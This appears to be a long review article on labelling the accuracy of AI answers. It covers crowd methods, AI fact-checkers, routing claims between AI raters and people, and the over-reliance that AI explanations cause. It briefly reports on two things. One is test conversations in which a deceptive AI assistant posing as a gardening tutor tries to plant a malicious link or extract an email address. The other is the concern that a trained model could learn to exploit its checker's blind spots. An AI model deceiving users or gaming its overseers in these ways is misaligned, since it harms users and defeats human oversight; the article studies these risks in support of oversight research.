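Their best-known example is the question of whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Many people say yes because it is a large, famous city, and they expect nearly everyone to agree. People who know the capital is Harrisburg say no, but they also expect most others to say yes. "No" therefore gets more votes than people predicted, though still fewer than "yes".

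The same could happen with the warfarin answer's claim of one extra bleed for every 25 patients. Suppose 70% of raters accept the claim and expect 90% of the others to do the same. The remaining 30% notice that the figure should be one in 50, but realize the mistake is easy to make and expect 75% to accept the claim. On average, raters predict 85.5% acceptance, but only 70% accept the claim, so "inaccurate" is the surprisingly popular label.

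Prelec and colleagues tested the method on subjects that included state capitals, art prices and skin lesions, and it made about 21% fewer errors than majority voting. It requires a minority who know the answer and understand why others will miss it. If every rater makes the same mistake, or if the raters who know the answer assume everyone else does too, the method can't correct the error.

### Agreement across viewpoints

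Community Notes, the system that the social network X uses to add context to misleading posts, looks for agreement between people who usually disagree. Users write notes, and other users rate them as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful, which count as 1, 0.5 and 0. The core algorithm predicts each rating as

μ + i_u + i_n + f_u × f_n

where μ is the overall average and i_u shows how generous the user is. The numbers f_u and f_n place the user and the note on a scale of viewpoints, so their product is positive when the two are on the same side. What remains is i_n, the note's helpfulness after allowing for viewpoint. In general, X shows a note if i_n reaches about 0.40.

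Suppose μ is 0.3 and users are equally generous. Nine users have a viewpoint of +1 and one has −1. A partisan note with an i_n of 0.2 and an f_n of 0.3 gets 0.8 from each of the nine and 0.2 from the other, an average of 0.74. A neutral note with an i_n of 0.44 gets 0.74 from everybody. The two notes have the same average rating, but only the neutral note's i_n passes the threshold.

The algorithm learns raters' viewpoints from how they have rated earlier notes, not from their age, nationality or party. It therefore measures differences in judgement more directly than Allen and colleagues did by balancing Democrats and Republicans in the crowds that rated news articles.

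The published notes seem accurate. Matthew Allen, Nimit Desai and colleagues (2024), in *Characteristics of X (Formerly Twitter) Community Notes Addressing COVID-19 Vaccination*, checked a sample of 205 and judged 97.5% of them entirely accurate. But the Digital Democracy Institute of the Americas, a research group, reported in 2025 that more than 90% of submitted notes never reached the public. Many of those were no doubt poor or unnecessary, but some will have been accurate notes that one side disliked or that too few people rated.

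A developer who used this rule for labelling should expect few false acceptances on politically divisive claims and many accurate claims left unlabelled. The rule would not catch the one-in-25 mistake, because people on both sides of politics are equally likely to make it. It also relies on ratings of helpfulness, and raters on both sides can find a note helpful even if it contains a wrong number.

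### Different backgrounds and different errors

Varied raters give better labels when they get different claims wrong. Raters from different backgrounds may or may not do so. Political balance, for example, helps if raters' errors follow party lines, but does little for a claim about drug doses. Even AI raters from seven companies may have learned the same mistakes from similar training data.

A developer can measure how much candidate raters' errors differ by having them all label the same claims, chosen from those that already have gold labels. The developer should calculate the correlation between their errors on the false claims alone, as Zhou and Lin did, because raters who share an error there all accept a false claim. A rater who is slightly less accurate than the others may still be worth hiring if they catch false claims that the others miss.

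Whether that rater improves the labels also depends on how the developer combines the votes. Suppose an answer contains a medical error, an arithmetic error and an invented citation. Three pharmacists of different ages, nationalities and politics would all catch the medical error but might miss the other two. A pharmacist, a statistician and a librarian would together catch all three, but if each noticed only the error in their own field, a majority vote would let every error through, two to one. The panel with mixed expertise would then do worse than the pharmacists. It does better only if a single objection, backed by evidence, is enough to make the other raters look again, and the developer then has to pay for the time spent on mistaken objections.

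## Which claims should an AI rate alone, and which should people rate?

Pharmacists, statisticians and librarians are expensive, and many claims don't need their expertise. A developer could have an AI rater label every claim and pay people to rate only the claims they are likely to judge better. To find those claims, the developer has to know where the AI rater makes mistakes and whether people get those claims right.

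### How an AI rater checks a claim

SAFE, which Wei, Yang and colleagues introduced in *Long-form factuality in large language models* (2024), shows the usual steps. A language model splits the answer into self-contained facts and drops any that are irrelevant to the question. For each remaining fact, it writes a search query and reads the results. For the sentence about the 2019 trial in the warfarin answer, the query might be "warfarin ibuprofen 2019 trial serious bleeding". If the results are inconclusive, the model writes another query based on what it has found, up to a fixed number of searches. It then reasons through the results and labels the fact as supported or not.

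The model can go wrong both in searching and in using what it finds. A query that repeats the claim's wording may find only pages that make the same mistake, as happened to people who searched for an "engineered famine". Even when the results are good, the model may rely on the wrong page or misread the right one.

Wei and colleagues compared SAFE's labels with crowd annotators' labels for about 16,000 facts in AI-written biographies. The two agreed on 72% of the facts. The researchers checked 100 of the disputed facts themselves and found that SAFE was right on 76 and the annotators on 19. Because the two can differ in accuracy only where they disagree, SAFE was more accurate overall by roughly 0.28 × (0.76 − 0.19), or 16 percentage points. SAFE also cost less than a twentieth as much as the annotators.

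Wei and colleagues called this performance "superhuman". The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objected that beating crowd workers is little evidence of how SAFE would compare with professional fact-checkers. The annotators had also checked the facts against Wikipedia, while SAFE could search the whole web, so part of its lead may come from having more sources rather than better judgement.

### AI fact-checkers in late 2026

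Niwa and colleagues paid about $7.50 per claim for labels from three annotators and used them to test six language models. The claims came from AI answers to 85 questions about misleading information on Japanese social media. Each annotator spent about three minutes on a claim. Of the claims that the evidence could settle, 21% were false.

The researchers varied how much of the checking the model had to do. The table shows macro-F1 out of 100, which weights the labels "supported", "refuted" and "not enough information" equally. Random guessing would score about 31.

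| What the model received with the claim | GPT-5.1 | Sonnet 5 | Four small open models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 54.9 | 60.0 | 44.4–49.0 |
| The passage that settled the label | 77.0 | 75.3 | 69.1–75.2 |
| The page containing that passage | 70.1 | 71.8 | 56.9–67.0 |
| Extracts from up to ten pages | 70.0 | 70.5 | 45.8–62.4 |

The small models did almost as well as the large ones when they were given the right passage. They fell behind when they had to find it among other pages, whereas GPT-5.1 and Sonnet 5 did almost as well as before. A real search would be harder for all of them, because Niwa and colleagues made sure the extracts included the deciding passage whenever the annotators had cited one.

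Even when given the right page, GPT-5.1 and Sonnet 5 labelled only about three quarters of the claims correctly. Labelling every claim "supported" would have been right 53% of the time. These scores don't measure how many false claims the models accepted, since some errors were settled claims labelled unsettled, or the reverse. Neither model is its developer's strongest, so newer ones would probably do better.

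All six models were less accurate on claims that directly answered the user's question than on supporting details. Sonnet 5 labelled 67% of the direct answers correctly and 77% of the details. Direct answers made up about a quarter of the claims, so a developer could feasibly have people check more of them. The experiment cannot show whether this would improve the labels, because accuracy was measured against human annotators' answers.

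The small models also tended to accept the answer they were checking. When one of them was given the claim and the deciding passage, it labelled 54% of claims "supported". When it was also given the user's question and the full answer, that rose to 93%, although its instructions warned that the answer might be wrong. An AI rater of this kind would work better if it judged each claim separately.

Accuracy can differ more between tasks than between models. Tseng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Large Language Models as Expert Annotators*, gave AI models the guidelines that experts had followed when labelling texts in finance, law and biomedicine. Four models matched between 64% and 69% of the experts' labels overall. They averaged 85% on one legal dataset and 45% on another. Telling them to reason step by step slightly lowered the average score of all four. The models are now old,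 and they classified texts rather than checking facts. Still, the 40-point gap between two legal tasks suggests that a developer should test an AI rater on each kind of claim separately.

### What routing can gain

To set up confidence routing, a developer tries different confidence thresholds on claims that already have gold labels and keeps the one that gives the most accurate results. Claims below that threshold go to people.

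Suppose routing sends a share s of the claims to people. On those claims, people are right with frequency h and the AI rater with frequency a. The labels on all the other claims stay the same, so the change in overall accuracy is

gain = s × (h − a)

Both h and a refer only to the claims that people receive. For example, suppose an AI rater is right on 900 of 1,000 claims and people would be right on 800. The developer sends people the 100 claims on which the AI rater is least confident. If the AI rater is right on 50 of these and people on 70, overall accuracy rises by two points, even though people are less accurate across all 1,000 claims. If the AI rater's confidence doesn't predict its accuracy, the 100 claims are effectively a random sample, so the AI rater would be right on about 90 and people on about 80. Sending those claims to people would then lower overall accuracy by about one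 point.

Routing some claims to people can raise accuracy by at most the share of claims that people get right and the AI rater gets wrong. To reach that maximum, the confidence score has to separate those claims from the rest. Good *calibration*, which means that labels given 80% confidence are right about 80% of the time, is not enough. A rater that is right on 69% of claims and reports 69% confidence in every label is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence scores don't help decide which claims to send to people.

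The formula also gives the cost of each additional correct label. If a human label costs $7.50 and people are 15 percentage points more accurate than the AI rater on the claims they receive, that cost is $7.50 / 0.15, or $50.

### A test with lay people and a small model

Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, tested routing on 1,886 items from nine existing collections. They recruited 424 lay people online and kept the 420 who passed attention checks. Three to five people answered each item, and they could search the web and use AI tools but not rely on AI alone. GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, answered each item 20 times. The researchers used its most common answer and averaged the confidence ratings it gave with that answer.

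Most of the items are questions to answer rather than claims to label, so the results apply only indirectly to rating. The researchers left one collection, SimpleQA Verified, out of the routing test because the AI made almost no mistakes on it. They set the thresholds on 40% of the remaining 1,586 items and measured accuracy on the other 952. The table shows results for the human participants' majority answer and for the two best routing rules, which scored the same.

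| Items | People | AI alone | Routing |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA Verified (short factual questions) | 81.7% | 98.3% | Not tested |
| FACTS Search (factual questions that need a search) | 69.4% | 86.7% | 88.3% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 44.3% | 68.2% | 69.3% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 12.5% | 19.3% | 19.3% |
| All collections except SimpleQA Verified | 49.9% | 68.9% | 69.3% |

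Routing raised accuracy by 0.4 percentage points, or four items out of 952. Three were in FACTS Search and one in GPQA Diamond.

People were right and the AI wrong on only 8.9% of items, so even perfect routing would have reached about 78% accuracy. Routing fell far short of that because the AI's confidence did not identify those items. Xu and colleagues examined the items in each collection on which the AI was least confident. On the 122 of these in the test set, the AI was right 37.7% of the time and the human majority 35.2%. The AI was less confident on hard items, but those items were hard for people too. By the gain formula, sending all 122 to people would have lowered overall accuracy by about 0.3 points.

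FACTS Search was an exception. On its 20 low-confidence items, people were right 45% of the time and the AI 30%. The formula predicts a gain of 20/180 × 15 points, or about 1.7 points, which matches the measured rise. However, people may have rated a slightly different set of items under the routing rules.

In FACTS Search, people and the AI also failed on different kinds of question. All 12 questions that only people got right, such as one about Catherine Deneuve's oldest film, could be answered with one simple search. The questions that only the AI got right required several facts, such as who won the presidential election in the year Nancy Pelosi was born. Assigning questions to people or the AI by the number of steps needed might therefore work better than assigning them by confidence, but nobody has tested this on new questions, and 12 examples are too few to rely on.

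The benefit from people could be larger than the study found. It had no expert raters, who would be most useful on GPQA Diamond and Humanity's Last Exam, and it used only one small AI model. If routing really adds 0.4 points, a study this small would also have had only about a 5% chance of detecting it. Xu and colleagues chose the sample size to detect a gain like the 1.6 points that routing added in the Google DeepMind study by Jain and colleagues.

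Other flaws may have made either side look better than it was. GPT-5-mini's training data may have included some of the public test questions. In GPQA Diamond, the correct answer was always the first option on the screen, which could have helped people who guessed. Xu and colleagues doubt it mattered much.

### Two candidate answers, or part of the question

Xu and colleagues also tried to make people more accurate on the low-confidence items. In one version, people saw the AI's two most likely answers with a short explanation of each. Individual accuracy on the 122 test items rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, just above the AI's 37.7%.

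Most of the improvement came from items that the AI had already answered correctly, where individual accuracy rose from 43.5% to 60.9%. A person can improve on the AI's label only when the AI is wrong, and on those items accuracy rose from 19.3% to 24.6%, a difference that could be due to chance. People adopted the AI's suggestion 77% of the time when it was right and 61% of the time when it was wrong.

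The suggestions may also have made people's errors more alike. On the 20 items from FACTS Search, individual accuracy rose from 31.7% to 36.7%, but the majority's accuracy fell from 45% to 30%, the same as the AI's own score. The drop is only three questions, but it would be expected if the same suggestion misled several people at once.

In the other version, the AI split each item into about nine subtasks, answered them and reported its confidence in each answer. People had to answer the subtasks on which its confidence was below 80%, about one in five. The AI then combined all the answers into one. The table compares majority accuracy on the low-confidence items from four collections.

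| Items | People alone | AI alone | With subtasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| FACTS Search (20) | 45.0% | 30.0% | 55.0% |
| QuALITY, questions about long stories (16) | 37.5% | 62.5% | 62.5% |
| Humanity's Last Exam (11) | 0% | 0% | 18.2% |
| GPQA Diamond (12) | 50.0% | 33.3% | 8.3% |

The method worked best when people could look up each missing fact separately. People received nearly half of the FACTS Search subtasks and found the facts that the AI then put together. They received almost no subtasks on the QuALITY questions, so most of that improvement came from the AI. The two successes on Humanity's Last Exam were also on questions that people could research in parts, including one about a note in a Scarlatti sonata.

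The GPQA questions usually required considering several pieces of specialist evidence together, which lay people could not do. In some cases, the AI was confident about every subtask and sent none to people, yet its final answer was wrong. Splitting a question doesn't solve the problem of confident mistakes, because people still see only the subtasks the AI is unsure about.

Splitting a question into subtasks can also leave out the original question. Three of the collections contain conversations in which an AI assistant may be trying to deceive someone, and participants had to say whether its behaviour was suspicious. One assistant, posing as a gardening tutor, tried to get a user to click a malicious link. The AI divided that conversation into ten subtasks about gardening, and none covered the tutor's behaviour. The method got every low-confidence item in these three collections wrong.

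Neither kind of help raised the accuracy of routing on the full test set above 69.3%.

### Will people still add accuracy as models improve?

Rishub Jain, who led both the Google DeepMind study and the one by Xu and colleagues, is betting that they will. In August 2026, Jain, Joshua Jacob and Alex Adams, all formerly of Google DeepMind, announced Sampura Research, a nonprofit in London that studies how to combine human and AI judgement. According to Goodtech's *Laisser l'IA contrôler l'IA est une illusion selon des ex-Googlers* (2026), Sampura plans to measure how well people detect faults in AI output, release open-source tools for testing models, and work out how to divide checking between people and machines.

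The founders accept that AI may match or exceed people on most tasks. They argue that people will keep making different mistakes from AI for many years, so human checks add protection that doesn't fail when the AI does. Another AI rater offers less of this protection because AI judges often make the same errors. Xu and colleagues add that an AI rater may share blind spots with the model it checks, and the model might learn to exploit them.

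Some of the results on deception support this view. In the false-tutor conversations, people caught attempts to coax out a researcher's email address that the AI missed, while the AI caught suspicious links that people missed. A routing rule based on the AI's confidence could not have used this difference, because on the three deception collections that confidence was no better than chance at separating its right answers from its wrong ones. However, the false-tutor collection was the only one on which people outscored the AI, and the margin was one conversation out of 60.

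The case against sending some claims to people starts with the speed and growing accuracy of AI raters. Deccan Chronicle's *Former Google Researchers Are Planning AI-Human Hybrid to Prevent Rogue Models* (2026) notes that studies suggest AI can find vulnerabilities in models better than people can, and that its lead may widen. Sending claims to people can raise accuracy by at most the AI rater's error rate. GPT-5-mini was right 98.3% of the time on SimpleQA Verified, so even flawless people could have added only 1.7 percentage points.

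Experts may face this limit too. Their score on GPQA Diamond was 13 points above GPT-5-mini's in the routing study, so sending them all such questions would have helped a great deal. But their score was 15 points below GPT-6 Astra's. Experts could still help with the few questions that GPT-6 Astra gets wrong, if a developer could identify those questions.

People may also get worse at rating claims. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that long use of AI systems erodes the skills people need to oversee them. Their position paper is about AI agents rather than fact-checking, but the same could happen to raters who settle only the few claims an AI rater passes on. Human accuracy in the gain formula would then fall while the AI's rose. Mitchell and colleagues think developers can counteract this by designing systems that keep overseers practising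 their own judgement.

Both sides could be right about different claims. On ordinary factual questions, AI raters are increasingly more accurate on average than people, and people without better knowledge or sources will rarely improve on the AI's ratings. Sampura's argument is stronger for claims where AI raters might all be wrong at once, but a benchmark of ordinary questions gives little information about such failures.

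A developer can look for the AI rater's confident mistakes by having people check a random sample of the claims about which it is confident. Confidence routing alone would never send those claims to anyone. If 2% of the confident labels are wrong, a random sample of 300 will contain about six mistakes and has about a 0.2% chance of containing none. At $7.50 per claim, the check would cost $2,250. It works only if people can recognise the mistakes, so they need the sources, time or training that the claims require.

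## What should an AI assistant show the person who rates?

An AI rater has usually searched the web, picked out quotations, reasoned about them and reached a verdict before it passes a claim to a person. A developer can show the person all, some or none of this work. Showing more gives the person more information, but it can also lead to *over-reliance*, accepting an assistant's wrong verdict when the person would have done better alone.

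### What critics catch and what they invent

Early experiments gave people critiques. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) asked people to list the flaws in short summaries of stories and articles. For half of the summaries, people also saw up to eight critiques from a language model and could adopt any they agreed with. They listed about 50% more flaws when they saw critiques. They could always read the original text, so the critiques mainly drew attention to things they had skipped or overlooked.

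The model may have been wrong about some of the extra flaws, and people may have accepted its mistakes. To check, the researchers had writers plant a flaw in some summaries. People found it 45% of the time with the model's critiques and 27% without them. The writers also judged every critique of their own summaries, and considered 71% valid when people had help and 73% when they did not. Because people wrote more critiques with help, the number of valid critiques per summary rose from 0.62 to 0.96, and the number of mistaken ones rose from about 0.23 to 0.39. A rater of factual claims with similar help would probably catch more false claims but also wrongly reject more true ones.

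A critique is also limited to what the model can put into words. Saunders and colleagues found signs that their model could often tell that a summary was flawed without being able to explain how.

In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) tried critiques on computer code. They paid contractors to hide subtle bugs in programs that ChatGPT had written, and trained a model called CriticGPT to find and describe such bugs. CriticGPT caught many more of the hidden bugs than other contractors did, although those contractors had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent about 50 minutes on each program. The researchers think this is mainly because people working alone wrote shorter reviews.

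CriticGPT also reported far more trivial or imaginary problems than the contractors did. Longer critiques tended to contain more real bugs and more imaginary ones. When contractors started from CriticGPT's critique and could delete, edit or add comments, they caught about as many bugs as CriticGPT alone and reported fewer imaginary ones. They often deleted comments but seldom added any, so they mainly filtered out the critic's mistakes. They could test an objection by running the code, but a lay rater often has no comparable way to check an objection to a medical claim.

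McAleese and colleagues also had CriticGPT read ordinary ChatGPT answers, mostly without code, that a first rater had called flawless. Where it reported a problem, a new rater read the answer with the critique. In 24% of these cases, the new rater agreed that the problem made the answer substantially worse. Raters who took a second look at flawless-rated answers without a critique gave a similarly poor rating only 6% of the time. The difference overstates how much the critiques helped raters, because those given critiques saw only answers in which CriticGPT had reported a problem. Some raters may also have agreed with a mistaken critique because it sounded convincing.

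### Convincing explanations that are wrong

Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, directly measured over-reliance on ChatGPT when people judge factual claims. The claims came from a game in which people use Wikipedia to write statements that will fool others. Five groups of 16 people each judged 20 claims, half of them true. ChatGPT read ten Wikipedia passages about each claim and wrote a short explanation with a verdict, which was right for 78% of the claims. The table shows how often people were right when ChatGPT's verdict was right and when it was wrong.

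| What people saw with the claim | ChatGPT right | ChatGPT wrong | Minutes per claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61% | 49% | |
| Ten Wikipedia passages | 79% | 54% | 2.5 |
| ChatGPT's explanation and verdict | 87% | 35% | 1.0 |
| Explanations for both "true" and "false" | 73% | 56% | |
| Passages, explanation and verdict | 87% | 43% | 2.7 |

Across all claims, people were right 59% of the time without help, 73% with the passages and 74% with the explanation. People who read the explanation therefore seemed to be as accurate as those who read the passages, in less than half the time. But when the explanation was wrong, people who read it did worse than people who had no help. ChatGPT's verdicts were right about 78% of the time, so people who read its explanations were no more accurate than ChatGPT.

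Showing people explanations for both sides reduced over-reliance, but they then did worse on the claims that ChatGPT had got right. One false claim was that the baseball manager Joe Torre ranked third in history for wins. ChatGPT wrote that Wikipedia ranked him third when asked to explain why the claim was true, and fifth, which was correct, when asked to explain why it was false. People who saw only these two explanations had to guess which one was accurate, though they could have settled the matter by reading the passage itself.

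Adding the explanation to the passages didn't clearly help either. People took slightly longer than with the passages alone, and most said they had relied on the passages. They were more accurate than the passages-only group when ChatGPT was right and less accurate when it was wrong, but with 16 people in each group, both differences could be due to chance.

The best display depends on how often the assistant is right. If that share is p, the figures in the table predict an accuracy of

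0.87p + 0.35(1 − p) with the explanation

0.79p + 0.54(1 − p) with the passages

The explanation is better than the passages only if the assistant is right more than about 70% of the time. Its accuracy will often be lower than that in a system that sends people only the claims on which the AI is unsure. The passages should then be the better choice, assuming people respond to the help in the same way on those claims.

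### Ten ways to present one fact-check

Jain and colleagues tested this on claims that were difficult for an AI rater. They took 1,918 sentences from answers that Gemini, Google's chatbot, gave to real users in late 2023 and early 2024. A typical claim was that phosphorus and nitrogen act as fertilizers for algae. Three raters specially trained in fact-checking voted on the gold label for each sentence.

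The AI rater was a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro that follows the usual steps of splitting, searching and judging, and also selects quotations from the pages it finds. The researchers ran it 50 times on each sentence and discarded runs with formatting errors. They used the most common verdict as its label and the share of runs that gave that verdict as its confidence. The AI rater was right on 87.7% of the sentences, and the majority vote of lay raters was right on 80.6%. An appendix to the paper gives the lay figure as 84.7%, which is still lower than the AI's.

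The AI rater was right on only 60.5% of the 280 sentences where its confidence was 62% or lower. Jain and colleagues recruited ten separate groups, averaging 72 people each, to rate sentences like these. One group had no help and could search the web as usual. Eight saw different parts of the AI rater's work. The last saw two full cases, one arguing that the sentence was accurate and the other that it was inaccurate. The table gives individual raters' accuracy on the 280 sentences for five of the groups.

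| What raters saw | All sentences | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results | 68.7% | No clear change | No clear change |
| Search results and selected quotations | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| The same, with reasoning and verdicts | 69.8% | 86% | About 45% |
| Two opposing cases | 64.9% | No clear change | No clear change |

The figure of 45% follows from the other numbers in its row and the AI rater's own accuracy.

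Search results with quotations were the only display that clearly raised accuracy overall. They helped when the AI rater was right and did no harm when it was wrong. Adding the AI's reasoning and verdicts helped even more when the AI was right, but caused so many mistakes when it was wrong that the overall gain was too small to distinguish from chance.

With these figures, the break-even point between the two displays is an AI accuracy of about 74%, close to the 70% from Si and colleagues' experiment. So two experiments with different claims and AI systems support showing people the sources without the verdict when the AI is often wrong. This helps because the result for quotations is not very strong by itself. Jain and colleagues compared nine kinds of help with the same unaided group, and one result as strong as theirs (p = 0.023) could appear by chance among nine comparisons.

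Quotations are probably safer than verdicts because an AI rater can find the right page and still draw the wrong conclusion from it. They are also easier to check automatically. The software behind this AI rater rejected any quotation that did not appear word for word in the search results, but no such check exists for the reasoning. Quotations can still mislead if they come from an unreliable site or leave out the passage that matters.

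Warnings did little to prevent over-reliance. Everyone who had AI help had read that the AI could be wrong, and some groups also saw its confidence, which was low on all 280 sentences. People who saw the AI's verdict and confidence score were still less accurate than unaided raters when the verdict was wrong. Offering people double pay for reaching 80% accuracy didn't reduce over-reliance either.

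The two opposing cases neither helped nor misled people, possibly because many ignored them. They were twice as long as the next longest display, and the AI rater had no training in arguing for both sides. The result is therefore weak evidence of how well a good debate would work on these claims.

### How much of the routing gain came from the evidence?

The 280 sentences make up 14.6% of the full set. In the first round of the study, the majority vote of unaided people was right on 71.3% of them. In a later round, people saw the search results and quotations, and their majority vote was right on 84.5%. By the formula for the gain from routing, sending these sentences to people adds

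0.146 × (71.3 − 60.5) ≈ 1.6 points without help

0.146 × (84.5 − 60.5) ≈ 3.5 points with the evidence

Adding these gains to the AI rater's 87.7% gives 89.3% and about 91.2%, which match the reported 89.3% and 91.3% apart from rounding. Unaided people corrected about 30 more labels than they made wrong, and people who had the evidence corrected about 67 more than they made wrong.

The evidence may not explain the whole difference. The later round was open to everyone who had taken part before, so many of its raters had more practice than those in the first round. Jain and colleagues also chose the 62% threshold because it gave nearly the best result on the same sentences they used to measure the gain. A threshold chosen this way will usually do somewhat worse on new sentences.

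Even the gain without help was four times the 0.4 points that Xu and colleagues found. On the 280 sentences, people were 10.8 points more accurate than the AI. On the 13% of items where the AI was least confident in Xu and colleagues' test, people were 2.5 points less accurate than the AI, so sending them all of those items would have lowered overall accuracy. The 0.4-point gain came from routing rules that sent people a different selection of items.

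The most likely reason is that many of Xu and colleagues' items were exam questions for specialists, whereas anyone with a search engine can look up whether phosphorus feeds algae. On their one collection of factual questions that people could research online, routing added about 1.7 points, almost the same as in the Google DeepMind study. Xu and colleagues also set their thresholds on separate items, which is a stricter test.

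### Practised raters need different help

Jain and colleagues later ran a third round with the same pool of raters, who had become more skilled. Unaided individuals were now right on 82.7% of all the sentences, up from 75.1% in the first round. On the 280 difficult sentences, they were right on 74.1%, up from 67.3% for the unaided group in the second round.

The search results and quotations no longer made a detectable difference, perhaps because practised raters could find equally good pages themselves. Raters who saw everything, including the reasoning, verdicts and confidence score, were right on only 70.0% of the difficult sentences, so the full display now made them less accurate than raters with no help. The same display without the confidence score had no clear effect.

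These results make the evidence look less valuable for routing. When practised raters handled the difficult sentences, overall accuracy was 90.3% without help and 90.5% with the quotations. Much of the earlier rise from 89.3% to 91.3% may therefore have come from practice. The comparison isn't exact, because each sentence got fewer votes in the third round, which makes the majority less reliable.

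Practice may not explain all of the improvement, because people could choose whether to come back, and those who did may have been more careful or interested from the start. Either way, a developer with a regular team of raters should test an assistant on that team. Every display in the second round increased the time people spent on each sentence, so help that works for newcomers may slow experienced raters down without making them more accurate.

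### Letting people question the AI

A developer can let raters ask for what they need, instead of choosing what to show them. Bowman and colleagues had people answer multiple-choice questions with the help of a chatbot that was often wrong. One set of questions came from MMLU, a collection of exam questions in many subjects. The other was about long stories, which people had only five minutes to consult. The AI scores in the table are the best the researchers got from the same model without human help.

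| Questions | People alone | AI alone | People with the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exam questions | 57.2% | 65.6% | 75.4% |
| Long stories | 48.6% | 66.9% | 76.8% |

People with the chatbot did about ten points better than the AI alone. They did about 18 points better than people alone on the exam questions and 28 points better on the stories. Combining four people's answers, weighted by confidence, raised accuracy further, to 78.0% on the exam questions and 86.0% on the stories.

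On exam questions, the participants asked the chatbot for facts and definitions before mentioning the question itself, so that its answer would not influence them too early. They also asked about each option in a separate conversation, which exposed contradictions. They came to trust its facts more than its long chains of reasoning. On the stories, they asked for quotations and checked them against the text.

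Only five people in the experiment worked on each set of questions, and the researchers left out one person from each group who had done far better than the rest without help. They also made the task easier by revealing the correct answer after every question, so that people could learn which tactics worked. Raters of real claims rarely get such feedback. Even so, people sometimes accepted false statements that sounded plausible. On the exam questions where the group was most confident, its answers were right only 81% of the time.

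### A simpler explanation for the gains

Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the conversations from this experiment and from a repeat by the same team with a stronger model. On the exam questions, people who ended up with the right answer had sent an average of 4.5 messages, and those who ended up with the wrong one had sent 5.6. People did best when they sent none. The researchers suggest that many people answered for themselves when they knew the answer and otherwise accepted what the chatbot said.

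People can score well by copying the AI's answers only on questions they can't answer themselves. Suppose a person knows the answers to 40% of the questions and guesses among four options on the rest. Alone, that person will score 40% plus a quarter of 60%, or 55%. If the AI is right on 60% of the questions the person doesn't know, copying its answers there raises the score to 76%. Both figures are close to the real ones, even though this person never notices a mistake by the AI. The person's advantage over the AI alone disappears once the AI can correctly answer every question that the person can.

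The number of messages doesn't prove that people used this strategy. They may have asked more about harder questions, which they were also more likely to get wrong. The pattern did not appear on the stories, where people could not have known the answers in advance but could check the chatbot's quotations against the text. The reanalysis therefore weakens the result on exam questions more than the result on stories. It covers no other studies, so it doesn't change the earlier findings on debate and critiques.

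In their first experiment, Recchia and colleagues chose questions that few people could answer from memory. They recruited 192 people online and gave each four questions, on contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. Each question had two possible answers, and participants' first guesses were right 55% of the time. Participants then questioned GPT-3.5 without access to other sources, with instructions based on tactics that had seemed to work for Bowman and colleagues' participants.

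GPT-3.5 had already answered 75% of the questions correctly. People who questioned it were right only 69% of the time, so they would have done better to accept its original answers. Another group first read an argument by the AI for each of the two answers and reached 73%. As in the experiment by Si and colleagues, reading both arguments made people more accurate on the questions the AI had got wrong. It did not clearly improve their overall accuracy.

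People gave the right answer in 72 conversations about questions that GPT-3.5 had originally got wrong. In 20 of these, the chatbot switched to the right answer and argued for it, so the success owed little to careful questioning. In 40 others, people caught it contradicting itself or pieced together useful information from its replies. People would find fewer contradictions in a more consistent model's replies.

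### Research after seeing the AI's answer

The participants in that experiment could not check anything online and spent only about seven minutes on each question. For the second experiment, Recchia and colleagues hired 106 freelancers to answer 48 questions in the same fields over several weeks, for $17.50 per question. The freelancers first stated how likely each answer seemed. They then read an answer and explanation by GPT-4, researched the question online for about 20 minutes without using AI, and gave a final judgement.

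Half of the freelancers also received six questions that GPT-4 had written to guide their research. When the task was to translate "cry" into Lojban, for example, GPT-4 suggested looking up the two verbs in the proposed translations. The freelancers with these suggestions were right 73% of the time and the others 74%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 was right 75% of the time, so the freelancers, who each spent about 16 hours on research, were almost as accurate as someone who accepted all of its answers.

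For the questions that GPT-4 got wrong, specialists judged that only 39% of its suggestions were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer. They considered 55% of the suggestions it had labelled as high priority to be useful. A model that has overlooked an important fact may also fail to suggest looking for it.

The freelancers became more confident in GPT-4's answer after their research, even when it was wrong. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, because the freelancers already believed GPT-4 was probably right. The freelancers' notes show how this could happen. Several found nothing that contradicted the AI and took that as a reason to believe it. One wrote, "I had no choice but to lean towards the answer AI provided".

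This reasoning isn't biased if a search would usually turn up a mistake, because finding none is then a good reason to become more confident. Here the freelancers often failed to find the mistake, because the questions were hard and the researchers had reworded them so that nobody could find the answers by pasting them into a search engine. The freelancers' confidence did rise less when GPT-4 was wrong, so their research was somewhat informative. To separate bias from difficulty, the researchers would need to compare the freelancers with people who did the same research without seeing the AI's answer, but the study included only ten such people.

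The results conflict less with the Google DeepMind study than they first appear to. Raters in that study did best when they saw quotations without a verdict, and the sentences they checked were mostly easy to look up. The freelancers saw a verdict before any evidence, and their questions required them to apply a legal rule to a case or choose between similar translations. They might not have known how to apply the rule even with a perfect quotation of it. Specialists who audited AI verdicts in their own fields benefited from seeing a verdict together with its evidence, probably because they could judge whether the evidence supported it.

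In both experiments by Recchia and colleagues, participants gave their own opinion before they saw the AI's answer, but this did not prevent the problem. Most were close to guessing at that point, so they had little reason to defend their first choice. None of these experiments asked for a label after people had read the quotations but before they saw the verdict. A developer could test this by revealing the verdict only when it disagrees with the label, and asking the rater to name the evidence that justifies any change. Comparing the labels before and after would show how often seeing the verdict led raters to correct a mistake or make one.

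## Does the best choice of rater change when the ratings train the model?

Most of the experiments so far tested raters on a fixed set of answers. In training, the answers change because the model learns to give more of whatever the rater accepts. A type of rater mistake that affects few labels at the start can therefore affect most labels by the end.

### Two kinds of wrong answer

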